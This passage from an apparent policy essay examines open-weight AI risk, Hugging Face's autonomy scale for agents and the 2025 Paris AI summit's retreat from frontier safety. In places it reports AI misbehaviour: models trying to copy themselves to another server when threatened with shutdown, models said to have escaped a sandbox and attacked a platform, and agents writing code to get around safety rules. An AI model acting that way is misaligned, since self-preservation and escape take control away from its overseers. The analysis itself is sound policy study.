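A related objection is that users can train away a model's safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) add in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that people also do this by accident, because even harmless training data can weaken safeguards when a developer adapts a model to a new task. This is a particular problem for Hugging Face because adapting published models is one of the main things its users do.

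A partial reply in the same framework is that the largest open-weight models need expensive computers and considerable expertise to run and retrain, so for now the danger comes mainly from well-resourced groups. That makes the lone novice less of a worry, but perhaps not for long, because one competent group can strip the safeguards from a model and publish the result. Other people then need only the means to run it.

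How urgent this is depends on how far open models are behind closed ones. In November 2025 the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the scientific assessment that governments commissioned at Bletchley, put the gap at less than a year. In February 2026 the latest full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), found that several companies had added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

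Together, these two findings are worrying. If the gap is less than a year, open-weight models should have reached a similar general level during 2026, and their users could remove the kind of safeguards that closed developers relied on. An open developer might avoid the problem by keeping dangerous biology out of the training data, so a model with equal general ability isn't necessarily as dangerous. Saying that a danger "could not be ruled out" is also weaker than saying it was found. Even so, by 2026 a dangerous open-weight model was a realistic enough possibility that this hard case could no longer be put off.

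Bengio and colleagues do not conclude that developers should keep their weights closed. According to Tse and colleagues, the 2026 edition says the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk. Those benefits include independent checks on developers' claims, research that requires access to a model's internal workings, private use on local machines and versions for neglected languages. Hugging Face was among the companies that reviewed the report before publication.

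The signatories of the 2023 letter would reply that criminals abuse closed models as well. They do, and closed developers' controls often fail. But a closed developer can act on abuse it discovers, whereas an open developer may never learn of it. The reply therefore doesn't settle whether releasing the weights would make matters worse.

A better answer is to decide model by model whether to publish weights. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers do so only when they have credible evidence that they can manage the risks. Tse and colleagues recommend stricter limits before an open release than before a closed one, because the developer can't undo an open release. Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open-weight models, is one of the two organisations behind their framework, so at least one developer with a commercial interest in openness accepts the principle.

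Such a rule would place little burden on Hugging Face at present. Özcan and colleagues found that some of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on its platform were about 400 times larger than others. Only the most capable models would need close examination before release, so the smoke-detection models, speech models and small classifiers that make up much of the Hub would be unaffected.

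Technical research may eventually make the choice easier. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for methods to make models reliably "unlearn" dangerous abilities and for ways to trace harmful models already in circulation. It describes current safeguards on open weights as relatively easy to remove.

### Loss of control and the case against fully autonomous agents

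Even if nobody ever removed them, ROOST's tools could also miss a loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. A content filter checks whether words or images break a rule, so it would not flag a command to copy a file to another computer, even if the file were the AI model itself.

The Columbia Convening's participants noted that filters and additional training work less well for agents, whose actions can look harmless individually but do damage in combination. They made agents one of their five priorities. That was a fair response for a research agenda, though ROOST's first products dealt with more familiar problems.

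Defenders of open weights can also argue that loss of control has little to do with openness. Tse and colleagues left loss of control out of their list of open-weight risks because they found "no substantial evidence" that open release makes it worse. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face's platform fits this view, since the models that escaped belonged to OpenAI and were running on its own systems. But loss of control has hardly ever happened, so a lack of evidence is weak reassurance. Tse and colleagues promise to add the risk if the evidence changes.

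Hugging Face's own researchers addressed loss of control more directly in the month of the summit. Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, argued that the more control people give to an agent, the greater the risk to people. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, and they included Luccioni and Pistilli. Their scale of autonomy has five levels, shown here with the example of planning a holiday:

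| Level | What the model decides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about how the program runs | It summarises hotel reviews |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths to follow | It sends a question to the flights page or the hotels page |
| Tool call | Which tool to use, and with what inputs | It fills in and runs a flight search |
| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order and when to stop | It searches, compares and books until the trip is complete |
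| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | It writes its own program to get past an obstacle on an airline's website |

The last step is crucial because an agent that writes and runs its own code can create functions nobody anticipated, including ones that get around safety rules. On the first four levels, developers decide which functions exist, so they can prevent an agent from, say, contacting outsiders.

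Mitchell and colleagues reached this view by collecting claims about agents from research and marketing, sorting the benefits and risks under 14 values such as privacy, accuracy and safety, and considering how each would change as autonomy increased. Their finding that risk rises with autonomy is a reasoned judgement, since they ran no experiments. Some benefits also rose, notably how much an agent can help its user. They judged the risks to safety the most serious because they can lead to deaths.

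They also used an example from 1980, when, by their account, American warning computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews ran to their stations, and the alarm ended only when people checked the report against other warning systems. The computers had no intelligence or goals, but they were dangerous because they were wrong and their warnings could lead to a military response. People prevented a disaster because they could still overrule them.

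This helps reconcile the paper with Mitchell's earlier doubts about how powerful AI is. Frontier-safety researchers usually worry that a model will become capable enough to defeat human control, whereas Mitchell and her colleagues worried that people would hand control to systems that make mistakes, which can happen at any level of ability. Their conclusions still overlap with those of frontier-safety researchers. They compared the danger of harmless steps that combine badly to the "paperclip maximizer", a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips pursues that goal at humanity's expense. They called for reliable ways to override agents and for tests to confirm that an agent cannot escape the limits people set. They also said that if anyone builds artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at nearly all mental tasks, it should not be fully autonomous.

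The paper's weakest claim is that full autonomy has "no clear benefit". The claim comes just after a list of benefits that grow with autonomy, and companies pay for agents because they need less supervision. It would be more defensible to say that an agent under partial human control offers most of the benefits with less of the risk. Even that depends on people exercising the control, and an employee who has to approve 300 actions a day will probably stop reading them.

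The boundary of the highest level is also unclear. The scale puts any model that creates and runs new code there, but elsewhere the paper defines full autonomy as running code "beyond predefined constraints". A programming assistant confined to a sealed-off computer is fully autonomous only by the first definition. The second is more sensible, because the first would mean opposing many ordinary programming tools. But the second makes safety depend on keeping the model confined, and the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face had broken out of a sealed-off environment.

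The proposal is also harder to carry out for open-weight models. A company that runs an agent on its own servers can require human approval for risky actions and stop the agent if something goes wrong. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can build an agent around the model without the approval step, and the person running that agent may be the only one able to stop it.

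## France's open-innovation agenda and where Hugging Face fitted it

The French government also wanted open models, but more for reasons of economics and power than of safety. With its open-innovation agenda, it was betting that France could catch up with American companies by building on AI that anyone can download and adapt. It hoped this would make the country less dependent on foreign suppliers and more attractive to investors.

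### Why openness suited France

A start-up that adapts an open-weight model avoids most of the cost of training its own. A ministry can run the model in a French data centre, where the developer cannot raise the price or withdraw the service. If good models become cheap and plentiful, more of the profit should go to companies that apply them in fields such as healthcare and manufacturing, where France already has large firms. Anne Bouverot, Macron's special envoy for the summit, made a similar argument to a parliamentary committee on 5 February 2025. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu Commission des affaires étrangères* (2025) records that she expected many open-source models and thought practical uses would distinguish competitors.

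Open weights do not bring full independence. Benoît Tabaka of Google France told the same committee that an open model still ties customers to a supplier if only one cloud company offers it. Models also need chips, so a French ministry that no longer depended on OpenAI could still depend on Nvidia. *Faire de la France une puissance de l'IA* (2025), a government strategy paper from the Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, describes the market for AI chips as close to a monopoly and puts the power of a planned French supercomputer at the equivalent of 25,000 Nvidia H100s.

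### From the 2018 strategy to the 2024 report

Macron launched a national AI strategy in 2018. Its first phase put €1.5 billion into research, including four institutes and the public supercomputer Jean Zay. A second phase, from 2022, added €1 billion through France 2030 to bring AI into companies. According to the Comité interministériel, the state wanted to support technology that met French and European needs for openness, frugality and trust. Most of what Hugging Face later brought to Paris fitted the aims of openness and frugality.

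Hugging Face probably did not put those words into the strategy. Pouget's (2024) analysis for the Carnegie Endowment, *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI*, traced Macron's support for openness in AI back to at least 2018, when Hugging Face was only a two-year-old start-up. The French government had treated open-source software as a route to French and European independence for at least a decade.

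By 2023 the government also had a possible national champion in Mistral. At that year's VivaTech trade fair, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, asked Macron how France and Europe would produce leading AI companies. In the French Tech Journal's translation, he warned against France and Europe depending too much on their partners for such an important technology. Macron spent 16 minutes explaining how France would support its start-ups while developing new rules. According to Pouget, however, France tried to weaken the restrictions on powerful AI systems during negotiations over the EU's AI Act and nearly stopped the law from passing.

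A government-appointed AI commission, led by Bouverot and the economist Philippe Aghion, reported in March 2024. In Pouget's reading, it largely dismissed the dangers of frontier models as hype. It suggested that talk of those dangers helped to justify barriers to entry, which would keep AI in the hands of the mostly American companies that already dominated it. The commission objected to a US order that made American computing companies tell their government when foreigners trained powerful models. It saw this as a way to slow foreign developers, make economic espionage easier and protect American dominance, although the order also imposed reporting duties on American AI companies. It wanted policy to focus instead on concentrated power, disruption to jobs and the erosion of languages and cultures.

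The commission was right that safety rules can protect dominant companies, but such rules may still prevent harm. Suppose a law requires a €5 million test before a model's release. That adds 0.5% to the costs of a company spending €1 billion on its model and 50% to those of a company spending €10 million, so the law favours the larger company. Whether the test is worth having depends on what the models can do. Lawmakers can exempt small developers by requiring the test only for models that took a lot of computing power to train. This would spare most people who publish on Hugging Face's Hub, but not Mistral, once it trained models large enough to compete with OpenAI's.

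### How a safety summit became an action summit

Macron decided to host a summit after the Bletchley meeting of November 2023, and put Bouverot in charge in early 2024, while she was finishing the commission's report. The organisers set up a working group for each of the summit's five themes. According to the government's *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, these groups met regularly from the summer of 2024, and the public-interest group had been meeting since June. The decision to widen the summit therefore dates from the first half of 2024, and the new name probably does too. By July, Pouget had already written that France had "deprioritized" the frontier risks that Britain had emphasised. Hugging Face's two official projects joined the programme months later.

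Bouverot told the parliamentary committee that she wanted the change to make AI more concrete, with examples from health, industry, the climate and education. In the press kit she promised a "shift from science fiction to reality". The organisers also wanted more countries to have a say, because only seven took part in all the main international AI initiatives and 119 took part in none. Bouverot also said openly that she wanted to make France and Europe prominent in AI worldwide by relying on open source and local talent.

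Macron put more emphasis on independence. In his introduction to the press kit, he called the future of AI a question of "sovereignty and strategic independence", but he also presented the summit's work on trust as a continuation of Bletchley and Seoul. He was blunter in his speech at the end of the first day, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (Macron, 2025). He told the audience, which included many investors and company heads, that they had to choose Europe and France for AI, and that this was "exactly what this summit is about".

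The Paris agenda, unlike Britain's, left out the possibility that an AI system could escape human control. The case for including more countries was strong, since people everywhere will live with the results of AI, but it doesn't explain this omission. Bouverot gave a separate reason in an interview shortly before the summit: "There's no evidence of that risk today." She thought the Bletchley summit had taken place during "a bit of a science fiction moment", when ChatGPT was new. In her view, the worldwide discussion had since moved on, and France had not caused the change.

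Bouverot's claim about the evidence was too strong even then. In December 2024, Apollo Research had reported that leading models tried to copy themselves to another server when a fictional scenario threatened them with shutdown. The models failed, and researchers had designed the scenario to see whether they would try, so this was weak evidence that a real escape was near. But it was some evidence, and more has followed, including the escape of OpenAI's models from a sandbox in 2026. Bouverot's argument that the summit should work from whatever scientific consensus existed was better, because experts did disagree about loss of control. Bengio answered that governments should take precautions against a risk this severe before scientists agree about it, as they have with environmental damage and human cloning.

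France still did some work on AI safety. In January 2025 it launched INESIA, a national institute that analyses large-scale risks to national security, supports regulators and evaluates models. Prime Minister François Bayrou called it a first in Europe, though Britain had announced a similar institute in 2023. Trust, one of the summit's five themes, also covered cybersecurity and serious risks from malicious use, but the organisers left out the frontier safety concerns that Bouverot considered science fiction.

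### How the government presented Hugging Face

The government grew more confident in describing Hugging Face as French. In May 2024, the French Ministry of Culture's *France 2030 AI as an accelerator and differentiator for innovation* listed it with Google, Meta and other companies with AI research or decision centres in France. By the time of the summit, the press kit placed it among France's "top champions", along with Mistral, H, PhotoRoom and Aqemia. The press kit also named Mistral, Hugging Face and scikit-learn, a free machine-learning library, as emblems of the country's "unique open source ecosystem".

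The strategy paper of 6 February listed Hugging Face, valued at €4.3 billion, under a heading about French companies that rival the world's largest, but the sentence below it says only that France is home to these companies' research or decision-making. Bouverot was also careful, telling the parliamentary committee that French entrepreneurs had created the platform. A month later, the company described itself to the White House as American.

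Hugging Face was connected to the French state through BigScience, a project it coordinated that built the large language model BLOOM on the state's Jean Zay supercomputer. At the hearing Sophia Chikirou, a left-wing deputy, asked what had become of BLOOM. When Bouverot answered that it still existed, Chikirou said she had checked the day before and it did not. Bouverot replied that anyone could still find it on Hugging Face, where researchers used it. By keeping a publicly supported model available after most people had stopped talking about it, the company's platform provided a practical service to a government that promotes openness.

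Macron, however, did not mention Hugging Face or open source in his speech of 10 February. The start-ups he named were Mistral, Owkin, Doctolib and Alan. This is most likely because he was promoting France to investors and talked mainly about talent, land, electricity and large contracts. Mistral had just signed an agreement with Peugeot and Citroën, while Hugging Face had no comparable deal for him to announce. The next day he called for "just and open access" to AI for the whole planet, according to Anadolu Agency's *France's Macron calls for equal access to AI for all nations* (2025). Access in that sense means being able to use AI, which a company could provide through a cheap closed service.

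### What they agreed on

Bouverot came closest to Hugging Face's position when Dominique Voynet, a Green deputy, asked her how France could develop AI that respected its values and the environment. She described a "third way", distinct from the American and Chinese approaches, based on smaller open-source models that would meet specific practical needs with less computing power and energy. Luccioni had been making much the same argument, and the Frugal AI Challenge put it into practice.

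The French government and Hugging Face also both stood to gain from helping smaller developers. If more people can build on open models, the government gets more French start-ups and Hugging Face gets more users.

They also shared doubts about a safety agenda led by the largest laboratories, but for different reasons. The French commission worried about American dominance, while Delangue worried about concentrated power in general and would have had the same objection to a French monopoly. Mitchell said before the summit that concern about existential risk had drowned out other concerns, and that much of the talk about it gave policymakers nothing they could act on now. Her case was better in 2023 than in 2025, because by then ministers had agreed in Seoul to work on shared thresholds for severe risk, which gave policymakers a specific task.

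### Independence and a global platform

Macron urged European companies to "buy European", arguing that Americans, Chinese and Indians already preferred good domestic products. The government planned to favour European products in public purchasing too, and the armed forces ministry and the national employment agency had already signed partnerships with Mistral. Hugging Face's Hub, by contrast, offers American and Chinese models alongside French ones, and the company benefits whichever one a customer downloads. Bouverot wanted open models that respected French values, and complained that the Chinese company DeepSeek's model could give slanted answers to political questions. An open platform lets a French company correct such a model, but also makes the original easier to get.

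Pierre Pribetich, a Socialist deputy, asked at the hearing how anyone could guarantee that open-source AI would stay open under financial pressure. Tabaka answered that customers should be able to switch between models and cloud companies. That helps customers leave a supplier but does not stop an investor from buying the platform. If Nvidia completes its purchase of Hugging Face, an emblem of French open source will belong to the leading company in a chip market that the strategy paper called close to a monopoly.

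### "Plug, baby, plug"

The €109 billion that Macron celebrated in his speech was private money from French and foreign investors for data centres, computing power and partnerships with French companies. He said it matched recent American announcements relative to the size of the two countries. He was about right by population. The United States has roughly five times as many people as France, so the equivalent American sum would be €545 billion. The pledge for Stargate, an American data-centre project announced in January 2025, was $500 billion. Both sums were pledged for later years, so the amounts spent may be lower.

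Macron offered investors 35 sites and plenty of low-carbon electricity, mostly nuclear. Playing on President Trump's slogan "drill, baby, drill", Macron said that in France "it's just 'plug, baby, plug'". Low-carbon electricity is a good argument for building data centres in France. According to the Comité interministériel, French electricity produced 21.3 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour in 2024, against an EU average of 292 grams in 2023. A one-gigawatt data centre running at full power all year would use 8.76 terawatt-hours. At those rates, its electricity would produce about 190,000 tonnes of emissions in France and 2.6 million tonnes at the EU average.

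France has less spare electricity than the slogan suggests. In 2024 it exported 89 terawatt-hours more than it imported, enough for about ten such data centres. The grid operator was already connecting data centres with a total capacity of five gigawatts, which at full power would use about half of that surplus. According to the press kit, the exports also helped France's neighbours meet their climate goals. If French data centres use the electricity instead, those neighbours may have to burn more gas.

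The government's documents show the tension between this pitch and frugality. In its press kit, the government warned that AI's energy use was on an "untenable trajectory" and would be ten times higher in 2026 than in 2023, but it also promoted France as a hub for data centres. Bouverot tried to reconcile the two positions by telling deputies that, with smaller, specialised models, France needed more computing power than it had, but not an infinite amount. That argument is at least consistent, because even efficient models use a lot of electricity if enough people run them.

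But the planned sites, some of which could draw up to one gigawatt, were far larger than frugal AI would seem to require. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, a one-gigawatt site could run roughly 700,000 of them, or 28 times the capacity of the planned French supercomputer. Investors are unlikely to build on that scale for smoke-detection models that run on a Raspberry Pi. A year later, at the summit in India, Macron put less weight on size. Digital Watch's *Keynote-HE Emmanuel Macron* describes his speech as a case for sovereignty, inclusion and responsibility over "pure scale and financial investment".

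### Lighter rules and more disclosure

Macron promised investors that France and Europe would simplify their rules and move faster, and compared the plan to the quick restoration of Notre-Dame. The government wanted to remove data centre projects from the remit of the national commission for public debate and to cut one level of court appeal, which it expected to save 9 to 18 months. Large projects could also get a special status that helps developers secure exemptions from species protection. These changes would give local people fewer chances to find out about a data centre's effects and object to them.

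When describing the European model for AI, Macron emphasised copyright, human creativity and child protection. CSIS noted that he chose these over fundamental rights, safety and trustworthiness, which had been central to the European Commission's approach since 2020.

Hugging Face also wanted light rules, but mainly for people who publish open models. It supported more disclosure about how AI systems work and what they consume, as Delangue's testimony to Congress and the AI Energy Score show. A government could satisfy both sides by requiring builders of large data centres to publish their energy use while leaving small developers alone. Faster permits and exemptions from public debate mean builders have fewer occasions when they must explain their plans, though these measures do not require secrecy.

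### The Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI

France's main response to AI's environmental impact was the Coalition for Environmentally Sustainable AI, which it launched on 11 February with the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology. The coalition brings together companies, researchers, charities and governments. *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (French Ministry of Ecological Transition, 2025) lists Hugging Face as a founding member, along with Mistral, Nvidia, IBM, Salesforce and Cohere. It does not list OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta or Anthropic. In *Coalition for Sustainable AI Shows Promise*, Panettieri (2025) pointed out the day after the launch that the big AI companies and cloud providers were missing.

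The ministry counted 91 partners, including 37 technology companies, ten countries and five international organisations. UNEP (2025) counted more than 100 partners and eleven countries. The partner totals probably differ because organisations kept joining. Greentech Innovation's *What to remember from the Forum for Sustainable AI?* reports that membership passed 100 within ten days. The eleventh country is probably India, which Greentech Innovation lists and the ministry does not.

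Members endorse a "shared vision", which the founding document of the Coalition for Sustainable AI sets out. They encourage the use of AI to help the environment, and support collaboration between governments, companies and researchers. They also agree on the need for work in five areas:

- standard ways to measure AI's environmental effects, especially its energy use
- assessments of the whole life of a system, from mining the metals in its chips to disposing of the equipment
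- ways for companies to report their products' effects openly
- research into AI that needs less computing and less data
- infrastructure and software that fit global environmental commitments

The first and third of these are close to what Hugging Face was trying to do with the AI Energy Score, and Luccioni said before the summit that she hoped the Coalition would lead to more transparency. But the text contains no targets, deadlines or penalties, and the founding document describes it as non-binding. A member that opened a gas-powered data centre and published no energy figures would go against the spirit of the vision but would not break any specific promise.

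AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies the effects of automated systems on society, refused to join for this reason. Its directors, Müller and Spielkamp, wrote in *AI Action Summit in Paris* that the Coalition would "merely feign resolve" about the climate crisis, and called such efforts "window-dressing". They were just as critical of "plug, baby, plug", which they thought copied the American approach of building ever more AI infrastructure, with nuclear power as the excuse. But they welcomed Current AI. AlgorithmWatch joined a separate group of more than 100 civil society organisations campaigning for sustainable AI.

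The Coalition does not appear to have replied to AlgorithmWatch directly, but its founding document already offered a defence. The organisers warned that AI in its current form "may exert an overall negative impact on the environment", and argued that engineers, investors and governments first needed to share facts, data and standards. They also said that joining signalled a strong will to act. The argument about standards has some force, because a legal limit on energy use would need a reliable way to measure it, and the AI Energy Score's difficulties with batching and closed models show how hard it is to compare systems fairly. Still, members could have promised to publish their own electricity use straight away, since companies can read their meters without an international standard.

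The Coalition's later work supports both views. In spring 2026 the Coalition for Sustainable AI (2026) reported about 220 members and the backing of 23 countries and international organisations. It had held events at the UN's ocean and climate conferences and started a group on using AI to protect oceans and coasts. It also helped run the Resilient AI Challenge, a contest to compress models so that they use less energy but stay accurate, and was preparing a guide to help public bodies buy sustainable AI. On 20 February 2026 it published *Standardization for AI Environmental Sustainability* (2026), an updated plan for coordinating the work of three standards organisations.

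These activities are useful, and the buying guide could matter a great deal if governments follow it. But the Coalition for Sustainable AI still had no legal status and asked its members for no money. Its online catalogue listed 41 projects that use AI to help the environment but only 25 that reduce AI's own footprint, the problem that had made a coalition seem necessary. Hugging Face was still on the Coalition's *Members & Supporters* page in 2026, and the oil company TotalEnergies had joined the list.

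A study of generative AI led by Resilio, a company that assesses the environmental effects of digital technology, may test whether companies will disclose more than they have to. It covers up to 16 kinds of environmental effect and needs data from chipmakers, cloud companies and model developers. The results are due at the AI summit in Switzerland in 2027. By spring 2026, only one company, the cloud provider Exoscale, had confirmed that it would take part.

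## Whether open-source voices moved the summit away from frontier safety

Hugging Face and the French government wanted many of the same things, but that doesn't show that the company influenced the government. France could have settled its agenda first and then welcomed a company that suited it. The claim that open-source voices such as Hugging Face moved the summit away from frontier safety needs three premises:

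1. The Paris summit did less on frontier safety than the summits at Bletchley and in Seoul.
2. Advocates of open-source and public-interest AI helped to cause this.
3. Hugging Face contributed materially to what those advocates achieved.

### What the governments signed

France released the summit's final text, the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), on 11 February. It lists six priorities: wider access to AI, open and trustworthy AI, innovation without market concentration, good work, sustainability and international cooperation. The word "safe" appears mostly in lists such as "ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Only one paragraph deals with safety directly. In it, the signatories praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits, noted companies' voluntary commitments, and promised to keep working on transparency and on AI's risks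 to "information integrity".

The Paris text does not mention weapons, large cyberattacks or loss of control. In *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, the forecaster Wildeford contrasted this with the Bletchley Declaration, in which France and others had warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The Paris text also contains no shared thresholds for severe risk, although ministers in Seoul had promised proposals on them.

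CSIS concluded that the concept of AI safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. Mark Scott wrote in DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) that safety was still part of the final text. Both are partly right, because the text kept the word but did not identify the dangers that had led Britain to start the summits.

Britain and the United States refused to sign the statement, for nearly opposite reasons. A British spokesperson complained that it did not "sufficiently address harder questions around national security", and Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* quotes a spokesperson for the prime minister giving a vaguer reason, that Britain would only sign what was in its national interest. The American government reportedly disliked the statement's emphasis on multilateral cooperation, inclusivity, diversity and the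 environment. Only the British refusal is evidence that the text was weak on safety, and even that is uncertain, because Britain may also have wanted to avoid a public split with Washington.

Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines had also signed at Bletchley but did not sign in Paris. The other 23 of the 29 Bletchley signatories, including China and the European Union, endorsed the Paris text. Most of the governments that had warned of catastrophic harm in 2023 were therefore willing to sign a statement that left it out.

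### The Safety Report and the companies' promises

The 298-page *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio and about 100 other experts released in full roughly a week before the summit, could have given it a scientific starting point. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher who wrote *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* for RUSI, a London defence think tank, said the organisers put discussion of the report in a back room. He added that participants had to arrange their own sessions on security threats and company safety frameworks in hotels around Paris. Wildeford also said the report was pushed into a side event. Both men are critics of the summit, but the less hostile CSIS also found the discussion of safety "far from the center stage".

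At a side event on 9 February, around 200 researchers, engineers and policymakers discussed how to secure powerful models, according to *Paris AI Security Forum 2025* (2025). Other side events dealt with loss of human control. But ministers could attend the whole official summit without having to respond to either issue.

The companies' Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit did better than the statement. Four companies later joined the original sixteen, and twelve of the twenty had published a safety policy by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also counted twelve. According to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI, and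 the remaining six had published no framework.

The Paris deadline probably helped prompt the commitments that Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI made before the summit. Wildeford welcomed them and credited the summits with prompting new commitments. However, none of the companies presented its framework at the event, and the governments did not ask for stricter ones. At both earlier summits, governments had used the presence of company leaders to obtain promises from them. In Paris the same leaders mostly talked about innovation and showed their products.

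Mistral was one of the six companies without a framework. The French government was better placed than any other to press it for one, but on the evening of 10 February Macron instead named the company among France's successes. Mistral was then about to miss the deadline it had accepted in Seoul.

### Safety projects on the official programme

The strongest evidence that the summit still took frontier safety seriously comes from the 35 Convergence AI challenges, the state-backed programme that also selected Hugging Face's two projects. The French government's list includes Apollo Research's tests for deception and a project by PRISM Eval, a company that specialises in red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a model to find ways to make it misbehave.

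PRISM Eval got a more prominent place than Hugging Face, whose contest had only a stand. In the French government's programme, PRISM Eval had about eleven minutes on the central stage to pitch a "GenAI Red-Teaming Leaderboard". These choices make it unlikely that the organisers wanted to keep frontier safety out of the venue.

Two projects out of 35 are still a small share, and testing does not settle what to do about the results. If Apollo Research finds that a new model lies to its developer about what it has done, someone has to decide whether the developer may release the model and who can block the release if not. Governments had begun to address those questions at the earlier summits, but they did not take them further in Paris. France supported technical work on frontier safety, including by founding INESIA, but gave up most of the diplomatic work. The summit therefore did less on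 frontier safety than the earlier ones, at least in what governments agreed and what their leaders discussed in public.

### Reich's three causes

Rob Reich, the Stanford political scientist who had taken part in the Columbia Convening, gave the best-known explanation that assigns open-source advocates a share of the responsibility. In Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights A Shifting Policy Landscape* (2025), he traced the move from safety to opportunity and national self-interest to three causes:

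- France's ambition to show that Europe could do more than regulate American companies
- the open-source movement, which he credited with "successfully steering discourse away from closed ecosystems"
- the success of DeepSeek, which had come close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost

Reich's view deserves some weight because he had no obvious reason to blame open source. He called ROOST the "bright spot" of the summit because it combined openness with safety. But he was giving his impressions in an interview, without evidence about what the organisers had read or whom they had met. He didn't say how much each cause mattered, and he didn't mention Hugging Face.

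His wording also leaves a gap in the argument, because steering a discussion away from closed systems is different from steering it away from safety. A minister could favour open models in general and still want to ban publishing the weights of models above some threshold. But openness and safety are linked, because limits on release are one of the main tools of frontier safety. Once governments see openness mainly as a benefit, they become less willing to discuss those limits.

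Mozilla's leaders approved of this change. Its chairwoman, Mitchell Baker, wrote in Mozilla's *Paris AI Action Summit* that people at Bletchley had treated open-source AI as a risk, whereas people in Paris increasingly recognized that openness was essential to safety. Linda Griffin, who ran Mozilla's global policy work, called the summit a "turning point" for the same reason in Tech Brew's *Lighter regulation was in vogue at the Paris AI Summit*. The final statement partly supports them. Its signatories named three principles for their work: science, policy standards, and solutions "focusing on open AI models". They did not include limits on dangerous models among these principles.

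DeepSeek had less influence on the summit than its prominence that week might suggest. The company released R1, the reasoning model that alarmed American investors, on 20 January 2025, more than six months after France had chosen the summit's themes. The release came too late to affect the summit's design, but it did affect the mood. The Innovator's *Key Takeaways From The AI Action Summit* reported new optimism that expensive closed models were "not necessarily the future". DeepSeek's influence is also hard to separate from that of the open-source movement in Reich's list, because R1 was open-weight and gave the movement its best publicity yet.

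DeepSeek's success was a reason for more concern about frontier safety. If a company can get close to the frontier cheaply and publish the result, dangerous abilities can spread sooner and to more people. Reich concluded instead that DeepSeek had refuted the idea that safety is a cover for corporate protectionism. That doesn't follow, since a company with a cheap new rival has more reason to want rules that would burden that rival.

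### Four ways to influence a summit

Advocates of open-source and public-interest AI could have influenced the summit by helping to set its agenda, supplying projects for it, lending it credibility, or changing what people meant by safety.

Open-source advocates had some access to the people who set the agenda. Baker signed her post as a member of the summit's steering committee. Earlier, Arthur Mensch of Mistral and Yann LeCun of Meta, whose companies both published open-weight models, belonged to the French AI commission that treated much of the concern about frontier models as hype. But it is unclear who persuaded whom, because Macron and Bouverot had both favoured openness well before the summit and may have chosen advisers who already agreed with them.

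In December 2024, Mozilla, Columbia and two French partners held a workshop in Paris as an official event in the lead-up to the summit. According to Mozilla's *Navigating the Future of Openness and AI Governance*, participants saw "a clear need to change the narrative around openness", especially among policymakers. Some suggested doing this through public-interest AI, which was already one of the summit's themes. The advocates were using an agenda that France had set, and with the summit two months away, they had little time to change it.

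The participants asked for wider access to safety tools and did not propose dropping safety. Some were frustrated by the belief that open-source developers didn't care about safety. But one of their arguments would have worried people in frontier safety. They cited the leak of Llama, Meta's language model, as a case where many of the feared harms had not happened. That is good evidence about Llama, but the fears about biological weapons mostly concerned more capable models that did not yet exist.

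The advocates' influence is clearest in the projects and institutions presented at the summit. Without Current AI, ROOST and the contests for small models, there would have been fewer concrete actions to announce. In the final statement, the governments listed the public-interest initiative first among their concrete steps and mentioned "showcasing energy-friendly AI innovation", which fairly describes Hugging Face's two projects. The organisers had room for 35 projects and the week included nearly 100 events, so this work did not have to come at the expense of frontier safety. But it meant that France could announce results without pursuing the Seoul agenda.

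Charities, universities and open-source groups made the summit look like more than an investment fair, though how much credibility they added is hard to measure. Some of them knew that lending it credibility was a risk. Griffin told Computer Weekly that people should be "very sceptical of claims against regulation", and Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned of "public interest washing". They stayed because they thought the summit gave their ideas more room than earlier summits had.

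There is better evidence that the meaning of safety changed. Tech Brew wrote that safety "wasn't completely absent" from the summit and gave the example of ROOST, which provides tools against child abuse material. The safety paragraph in the final statement begins with the need for "Trust and Safety", in capitals, the name of the field that moderates online content. The only risk the paragraph singles out is to information. The drafters may just have been combining the summit's trust theme with the older word "safety". Either way, a government could sign the statement, support ROOST and truthfully say it was working on AI safety without doing anything about models that help people make weapons.

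### Other explanations

France's decision to widen the agenda came before nearly everything the advocates did for the summit, and it alone explains most of the programme. Bouverot regarded loss of control as science fiction. Macron and the European Commission wanted investment, and during the summit the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced a plan to raise €200 billion for AI, including €50 billion of public money. Governments hoping to attract that much capital have a strong reason to talk about opportunity, regardless of what Mozilla or Hugging Face tells them.

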